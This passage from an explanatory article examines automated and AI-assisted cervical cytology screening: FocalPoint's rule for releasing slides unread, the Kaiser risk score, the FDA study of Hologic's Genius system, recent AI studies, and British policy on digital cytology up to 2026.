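The assumption most likely to fail is that the threshold would still be right under HPV-first screening. Wales had trouble when two laboratories saw more disease than the calibration had allowed for, and HPV-first screening would raise the share of slides from women with disease about eightfold. Recalibrating on HPV-positive slides might correct the threshold, but it could also change both ratios.

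An error would matter less in one respect, because the programme doesn't return an HPV-positive woman with a negative slide to routine screening. It tests her again sooner and refers her for colposcopy if she stays positive. According to NHS Digital's *Data quality statement*, 1.7% of the women referred this way have CIN2+, even though human readers found their slides negative, compared with 38.5% of those referred with HPV and an abnormal slide. The women with negative slides are a selected group, since their infection has persisted.

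HPV-first screening also changes the reader's task. An article in the British Association for Cytopathology's *SCAN* (2016) predicted that cytologists who know a woman has HPV will call more doubtful slides abnormal, which will find more disease but also cause more false alarms. Abnormal slides are also no longer rare among those being read, so there is less reason to have a machine remove the normal ones.

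### An automated rule-out that people accepted

The HPV test is also an automated rule-out. It clears about 92% of women, and no one gives their samples a rapid review. FocalPoint marks only about 22% of slides "no further review". Health services accepted the HPV test, though they had been cautious about leaving a fifth of slides unread.

Negative predictive value can't explain why. Nuttall quotes 99.7% for a negative HPV test, while the figure for NFR on routine slides in Manchester was 99.95%. These figures come from studies that differed in how thoroughly cleared women were checked for disease.

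The HPV test can find disease that a reader would miss, because it detects the virus even if the slide has no visibly abnormal cells. Replacing the first reading with it can therefore raise the number of cases found, whereas NFR can only save time.

Researchers had also tested HPV screening in randomised trials that followed women into later screening rounds. If the HPV test wrongly cleared many women, those screened with it would later be diagnosed with precancer or cancer more often than those screened by cytology. One of these trials, HPV FOCAL, had a separate "safety" group in which HPV-negative women returned after two years instead of four.

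According to Castanon, there is strong evidence that HPV testing protects better against invasive cancer. The current English guidance, *Cervical screening guidance for laboratories providing HPV testing and cytology services*, also states that HPV testing reduces the risk of cancer compared with cytology. It adds that women who test negative can safely wait longer for their next test because cancer develops slowly.

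NFR never had a trial like this. Troni and colleagues' randomised follow-up in Italy was too small, and the Welsh study compared groups that differed from the start. In Wales, about 2.2 in 10,000 women developed cancer within three years of a manual negative. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, a trial would have needed about 145,000 women with NFR slides and as many similar women whose slides people had read. At the usual NFR rate, researchers would have had to scan well over a million slides, half of them only to identify the comparison group.

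Reviewing the old slides of women who later developed cancer could still reveal some of the machine's mistakes. A woman whose slide the machine wrongly cleared in 2015 might only now be developing cancer. But these reviews are becoming harder to do. The English guidance *Reviewing historic SurePath slides* warns that staff have had no routine exposure to this kind of slide since at least 2019, and that their reviews are not reliable enough for use in legal cases.

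## Slide scoring and digital cytology since 2018: Kaiser Permanente and the Genius system

In 2018 researchers at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health provider, and the US National Cancer Institute published a method of cervical screening in which nobody reads a slide. It did about as well as human cytology, but it doesn't seem to have entered practice. American regulators accepted a newer system, Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, but it shows a person pictures of cells from every slide. As of late 2026, FocalPoint still appears to be the only machine that allows an American laboratory to report a cervical slide as negative without anyone reading it.

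### A risk score in place of a reader

FocalPoint's score sorts slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. In *Automated cervical screening and triage, based on HPV testing and computer-interpreted cytology*, Yu, Hyun and colleagues used the features the machine measures to build a different score that predicts which HPV-positive women have precancer. They had already tried the idea on women referred for further examination, according to Healio (2018).

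Machines can do every step of the resulting procedure. The laboratory first tests each woman for HPV. If she is positive, it identifies the type of virus and scans her slide. Types 16, 18 and 45 carry the highest risk. Under the usual rule, a woman with one of these types or an abnormal slide goes to colposcopy. Yu and colleagues used a high computer score as the second criterion instead of an abnormal slide. The remaining HPV-positive women come back for another test in a year.

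The researchers applied this to 1,839 women who had tested positive for HPV at Kaiser in 2010. They searched the women's medical records for CIN3 or adenocarcinoma in situ, the equivalent precancer of glandular cells. The median follow-up was 3.7 years, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

| Strategy for HPV-positive women | Women deferred for a year | Precancer sent to colposcopy at once | Missed share |
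|---|---|---|---|
| HPV type and computer score | 38.4% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| HPV type and human cytology | 37.4% | 89.1% | 10.9% |

The computer deferred slightly more women but slightly fewer of those with precancer, though the difference in precancer probably amounts to a few cases. If one in ten of the 1,839 women had precancer, 2.6 percentage points would be about five women. The HPV test also accounts for some of the result, since a woman with type 16 goes to colposcopy whatever her slide score. But Yu and colleagues report that the score matched cytology before they added the virus types.

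The medical records may have favoured the human readers. Kaiser's doctors presumably acted on the human result in 2010, so a woman with an abnormal reading would have had a biopsy soon afterwards. A woman whom only the computer flagged might have waited years for one, and her lesion could have healed in the meantime.

The 8.3% is not directly comparable with the 0.9% of CIN2+ that NFR missed on routine slides in Manchester, because the Kaiser rule deferred nearly twice as large a share of women. Leaving a similar share of Manchester's routine slides unread (38.6%) would have missed 5.3% of CIN3+. The Kaiser researchers also counted disease that doctors found years later, some of which had probably left no trace on the original slide.

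Deferred women still have a substantial risk. If 5% of HPV-positive women have precancer, the share among those deferred is 5% × 8.3 / 38.4, or about 1.1%. A wait of three or five years would be hard to justify for these women, but one year is short compared with the decade or more that cancer usually takes to develop.

Yu and colleagues then compared the score with human cytology in 243,807 women screened in 2016 and 2017, and found a strong correlation (P < 0.001). This test was much larger but used a weaker standard, agreement with human readers. The P value adds little, since with so many women a correlation of 0.007 would reach it. The score still tracked cytology six or seven years after the 2010 slides, which is more useful to know because Welsh laboratories had trouble with calibration.

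### Why the Kaiser score stayed on paper

The researchers wrote that their findings "strongly support the feasibility of totally automated cervical screening without cytology", and they hoped to bring screening to regions that lack cytologists. FocalPoint seems poorly suited to those regions, because it can't measure slides with unsuitable preparation or staining, and nobody there could read the slides it rejected. *A Deep Learning Model for Cervical Cancer Screening on Liquid-Based Cytology Specimens* (Kanavati, Hirose and colleagues, 2022) cites failure rates of 2.5% to 5.9% in the United States, 18.1% in Japan and 30.8% in Brazil.

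No health service seems to have adopted the score. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute went on to automate a different test, the dual stain, which colours two proteins that appear together in cells that HPV is transforming. Stanek-Widera and colleagues report that software reading these slides detected 88.1% of CIN3+ in HPV-positive women and would have sent 41.9% of the women to immediate colposcopy, compared with 60.1% for ordinary cytology. The National Cancer Institute noted that a fully automated version would need further regulatory approval, although the FDA had already approved the test with human readers.

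### Thirty pictures and a whole slide

The FDA authorised Genius on 31 January 2024, according to Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*. It used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor.

The scanner photographs the entire area of cells on a ThinPrep slide and produces a single image with cells at different depths in focus. This is called whole-slide imaging. A neural network then searches the image, which typically contains 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and picks out the objects (single cells or clusters) most useful for a diagnosis.

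A cytotechnologist sees these objects on a monitor as a gallery of five rows of six pictures and can call up six more for any row. Abnormal cells have priority in the first four rows. If there is space, the software adds the cells a reader needs to judge whether the sample is adequate. The last row shows infectious organisms, if there are any.

The whole-slide image appears beside the gallery, and the cytotechnologist can pan and zoom it but must look at the entire gallery before reporting a result. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, someone must examine the glass slide under a microscope. The FDA's summary sets no minimum for how much of the whole-slide image a person must search, so Genius is a form of guided reading, although it makes the rest of the slide easier to reach than the ThinPrep Imaging System does.

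Hologic tested the gallery on 37 slides, each scanned nine times and reviewed by three cytotechnologists. Thirty of the slides were abnormal, including five with atypical glandular cells, which the older machine had handled badly. The cytotechnologists saw at least one abnormal object in all 810 reviews of the abnormal slides. But 30 slides are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about one in ten. The cytotechnologists marked something as abnormal in 16% of their reviews of normal slides.

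### The 1,994-slide study

Hologic's main study took place at four American laboratories. Each laboratory had three teams, each made up of a cytotechnologist and a pathologist. Every team read all of its laboratory's slides manually, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System and finally with Genius, with at least 14 days between readings. This gave 5,982 readings by each method.

A separate panel decided the correct grade of every slide, including those that all the teams had called negative. The AutoPap approval study had not checked slides of that kind. But as in the original ThinPrep trial, the panel based its decisions on the slides, not on tissue.

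The results below are for the 1,960 slides the panel considered good enough to read. "ASC-H" means atypical squamous cells that might be HSIL.

| Panel's grade | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, ThinPrep Imaging System | Sensitivity, Genius | Specificity, manual | Specificity, ThinPrep Imaging System | Specificity, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical cells or worse | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
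| LSIL or worse | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| ASC-H or worse | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

Manual reading and Genius both had a sensitivity of 66.7% for cancer. Genius was significantly more sensitive than manual reading for LSIL and the more serious grades, but significantly less specific at every grade in the table. Its advantage over the ThinPrep Imaging System for HSIL was 3.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.0 to 7.4).

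The FDA also published the results for each laboratory, and these make the gain for HSIL look much less secure.

| Laboratory | Readings of HSIL-or-worse slides | Correct, manual | Correct, Genius | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 181 | 193 | +12 |
| 2 | 231 | 202 | 179 | −23 |
| 3 | 204 | 111 | 171 | +60 |
| 4 | 180 | 141 | 156 | +15 |
| All | 858 | 635 | 699 | +64 |

Laboratory 3 accounts for 60 of the 64 additional correct readings. Its teams recognised only 54% of these slides when reading manually. In the other three laboratories combined, manual reading was correct 524 times out of 654 and reading with Genius 528 times, but specificity fell from 96.5% to 94.6%. Genius may therefore help weak readers a lot and good readers hardly at all, although four laboratories are too few to be sure.

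Most of the improvement for HSIL also came from better grading. Negative reports on high-grade slides, the more serious mistake, were about equally common with both methods.

| Panel's grade | Readings | Called negative, manual | Called negative, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIL | 579 | 31 | 11 |
| ASC-H | 210 | 30 | 19 |
| HSIL | 762 | 23 | 23 |
| Cancer | 96 | 1 | 4 |

Among the 23 missed HSIL readings, there was only one case in which the same team called the same slide negative both manually and with Genius. The teams could evidently recognise HSIL on most of these slides but missed it in one session, so a second look would probably have caught nearly all of them.

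Teams also raised more false alarms with Genius. Among slides that the panel called normal, they reported ASC-H or worse in 2.2% of readings with Genius and 1.2% manually. That is about ten more women per 1,000 with normal slides who might need a colposcopy. But Genius helped teams recognize unsatisfactory slides, a weak point of earlier guided reading. They flagged these in 82 of 102 readings with Genius, compared with 63 manually, perhaps because the software counts the cells.

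The study design limits these comparisons. The teams always used Genius last, after they had already seen each slide twice. Also, 36% of the readable slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, so all the methods probably looked more sensitive than they would in routine work.

### Why Genius has no "no further review" category

Genius produces a gallery from each slide, and the FDA authorised the system as an aid to a person making a diagnosis. It doesn't score the slide, rank it against others or classify it as normal, so a laboratory has no result from the machine on which to base an NFR rule.

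The FDA was mainly concerned that the gallery might omit abnormal cells or that the person might misinterpret the images, and it relied on testing, labelling and training to control both risks. Hologic had measured how well people performed with the gallery, but not how often the software could correctly classify a slide as normal by itself. A company that wanted to release slides unread would have to add a slide score and test it. It would presumably also need a new authorisation, because the FDA's definition of this type of device covers only devices that assist a person. The authorised software is locked, so it does not learn from the slides it scans.

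The human check can be very quick. As with the ThinPrep Imaging System, a cytotechnologist may review up to 200 slides in an eight-hour day, or one every 144 seconds. The median times of the 12 cytotechnologists in the study ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per slide. Spending about a second and a half on each of the 30 pictures would use up the full 46 seconds, leaving no time to look at the rest of the slide.

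The FDA found little connection between speed and accuracy, but 12 readers are too few to rule one out. The slowest reader had the highest sensitivity for atypical cells (98.0%) and by far the lowest specificity (72.6%), which suggests that this reader spent some of the extra time worrying about normal cells.

### AI studies of 2025 and 2026

*Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that photographs a slide at up to 40 depths and builds a three-dimensional image. Software then classifies each cell and counts those that look like LSIL or HSIL. The researchers, some of whom work for the Tokyo company CYBO, tested the system on 1,124 slides from four Japanese centres.

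The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal slide scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The reported AUC was 0.86 to 0.91 for LSIL or worse and 0.89 to 0.97 for HSIL or worse. The lowest figure for LSIL or worse came from the community screening centre, where the women are probably the most like those in a national programme.

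These figures don't show whether the software could safely clear slides. Suppose that its AUC is 0.90 and a laboratory clears the lowest-scoring quarter of the normal slides, along with any abnormal slides that score as low. The missed share depends on how the abnormal slides are spread:

- If the scores of normal and abnormal slides follow two bell curves of equal width, the laboratory misses about 0.6% of the abnormal slides.
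- If a fifth of the abnormal slides score just like normal ones and the rest score higher than every normal slide, the AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1, which is also 0.90. The laboratory then misses 0.2 × 25%, or 5%.

The second case is exaggerated, but slides with very few abnormal cells could behave somewhat like it. Nitta and colleagues set no threshold for clearing slides and don't report what share of slides would be cleared or what share of abnormal slides would be missed. They judged the software against the human cytology result. They also compared its counts with HPV status. Among slides that people had read as negative, the software found more abnormal cells on those from women with HPV, so some of its apparent false alarms may be abnormalities that the human readers missed. They call the system autonomous but write that it needs further development and validation.

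The problem is common in this field. *A bibliometric analysis and visualization of trends in cervical cancer screening technologies* gives an AUC of 0.947 for the AICCS system in a prospective evaluation, which leaves the same question open. Test sets can also be too easy. Kanavati and colleagues' software had an AUC of 0.96 on slides where two cytoscreeners had agreed on the diagnosis, and 0.89 on a set with a more realistic share of abnormal slides, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

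Other recent studies have tested software that assists a reader. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) chose 485 old cases for *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, including 185 with atypical glandular cells. Such a set is useful for studying a rare abnormality but can't show how many slides a laboratory could leave unread.

Screening programmes in China have used Landing AI's software on a large scale. Stanek-Widera and colleagues say that it is certified to make diagnoses, but they describe the main function of such systems as finding abnormal cells for a cytotechnologist to confirm. They give no figures for slides released unread or for disease on those slides.

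Most of the studies that report enough to calculate the share of cases missed concern women with a positive HPV test or a doubtful slide. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe one in which software examined slides with atypical cells of undetermined significance. It identified 92.9% of the women with CIN2+ and correctly passed 49.7% of those without it.

| Study | Share cleared or deferred | Missed share | Reference standard |
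|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, score and HPV type | 38.4% of HPV-positive women | 8.3% | CIN3 or glandular precancer in medical records |
| Automated dual stain | 58.1% of HPV-positive women | 11.9% | CIN3+ |
| Software for slides with atypical cells | Under 50% | 7.1% | CIN2+ |
| Nitta and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Human cytology |

The first three procedures sort women whom another test has already marked as higher risk. A programme would use them to decide who needs a colposcopy now, and would probably see the other women again fairly soon. Their missed shares are much higher than FocalPoint's on routine slides, and would be hard to defend if a woman then waited several years to be seen again.

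### Britain: faster reading first

Britain's interest in AI comes mainly from a shortage of staff. The Institute of Biomedical Science, the professional body for laboratory scientists, reports in *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) that a 2024 survey found 60 of 426 cytology posts vacant. In England, 89% of women received their results within 14 days in 2023–24, against a target of 98%.

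The institute describes a 2026 BMJ Open model by Wilson and colleagues of how Genius would affect England's HPV-based programme. The model covers 479,125 slides a year.

| | Manual microscopy | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of staff time per slide | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| Staff hours per year | 103,151 | 31,842 |

The saving is 71,309 hours, or 69%. The model leaves out slides that won't scan properly. If these made up 4% of slides, the highest local estimate, reading them manually would reduce the saving only to about 66%. The assumed reading times affect the saving far more.

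Wilson and colleagues assumed that both methods are equally accurate and lead to the same referrals. The FDA study gives some reason to doubt this, since Genius readers called more normal slides abnormal. If that happened in England, senior staff would check more slides and clinics would do more colposcopies. The model also leaves out much of the cost of scanning, training and computer systems.

Every slide is read in this model. By the model's figures, clearing a fifth of slides unread would save a laboratory service at most about 20,600 hours a year under manual reading, but only 6,400 with Genius. The real savings would be smaller, because cleared slides are mostly normal and normal slides are quick to read. Digital reading therefore removes most of the labour that automated rule-out could have saved, which may explain why there is little pressure to leave slides unread.

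The UK National Screening Committee, which advises all four nations, has not recommended AI-assisted cytology for routine use. It endorsed digital pathology in 2023 for cervical tissue but not for slides of loose cells (UK NSC, *Adult screening programme*). The committee discussed digital cytology in November 2025, according to the British Association for Cytopathology's *Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting*. An evidence summary is on the work plan for 2026 to 2027, according to draft minutes (UK NSC, 2026). In March, the committee reported a meeting with ten organisations that are developing new screening tests or equipment (UK NSC, 2026).

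That review was still under way in July 2026, when the institute published its position. By then, Scotland had approved digital cytology in principle, provided that a validation shows it is no worse than current practice. The committee's methods group had also advised on a proposed evaluation in North Bristol.

Professional bodies disagree about how ready digital cytology is. The Royal College of Pathologists says that current digital technology is not yet suitable for cytology specimens. The Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) wants the NHS to begin using it under controlled conditions, a position it drew up in 2024 after a roundtable held with Hologic. It had noted in an earlier policy paper that laboratories in Europe, Australia and New Zealand already used the technology routinely. But the IBMS insists that trained staff remain responsible for interpreting and reporting every result.

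### Who may clear a slide in late 2026

| Country | System | May a laboratory release slides unread? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FocalPoint | Yes, up to 25% of successfully processed slides, within the original limits |
| United States | ThinPrep Imaging System | No, a person examines the selected fields |
| United States | Genius | No, a person reviews the entire gallery |
| United Kingdom | FocalPoint | No, the NHS withdrew its NFR guidance in 2020 |
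| United Kingdom | Genius and other AI systems | No, and the national review continues |

Genius is the only digital cytology system the FDA has cleared, according to both Hologic's *Genius Cervical AI* and Stanek-Widera and colleagues. In May 2026, Stanek-Widera and colleagues still described FocalPoint as an approved machine that labels some slides "no further review". Several newer systems have the European CE mark, including CytoProcessor and Techcyte's SureView, which a laboratory in Austria has adopted. Both help a person find abnormal cells.

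It is unclear whether any American laboratory still uses FocalPoint's permission. The insurer Aetna's policy, *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, lists the machine as a covered aid to screening, but the same entry lists PAPNET, which lost its approval in 2009.
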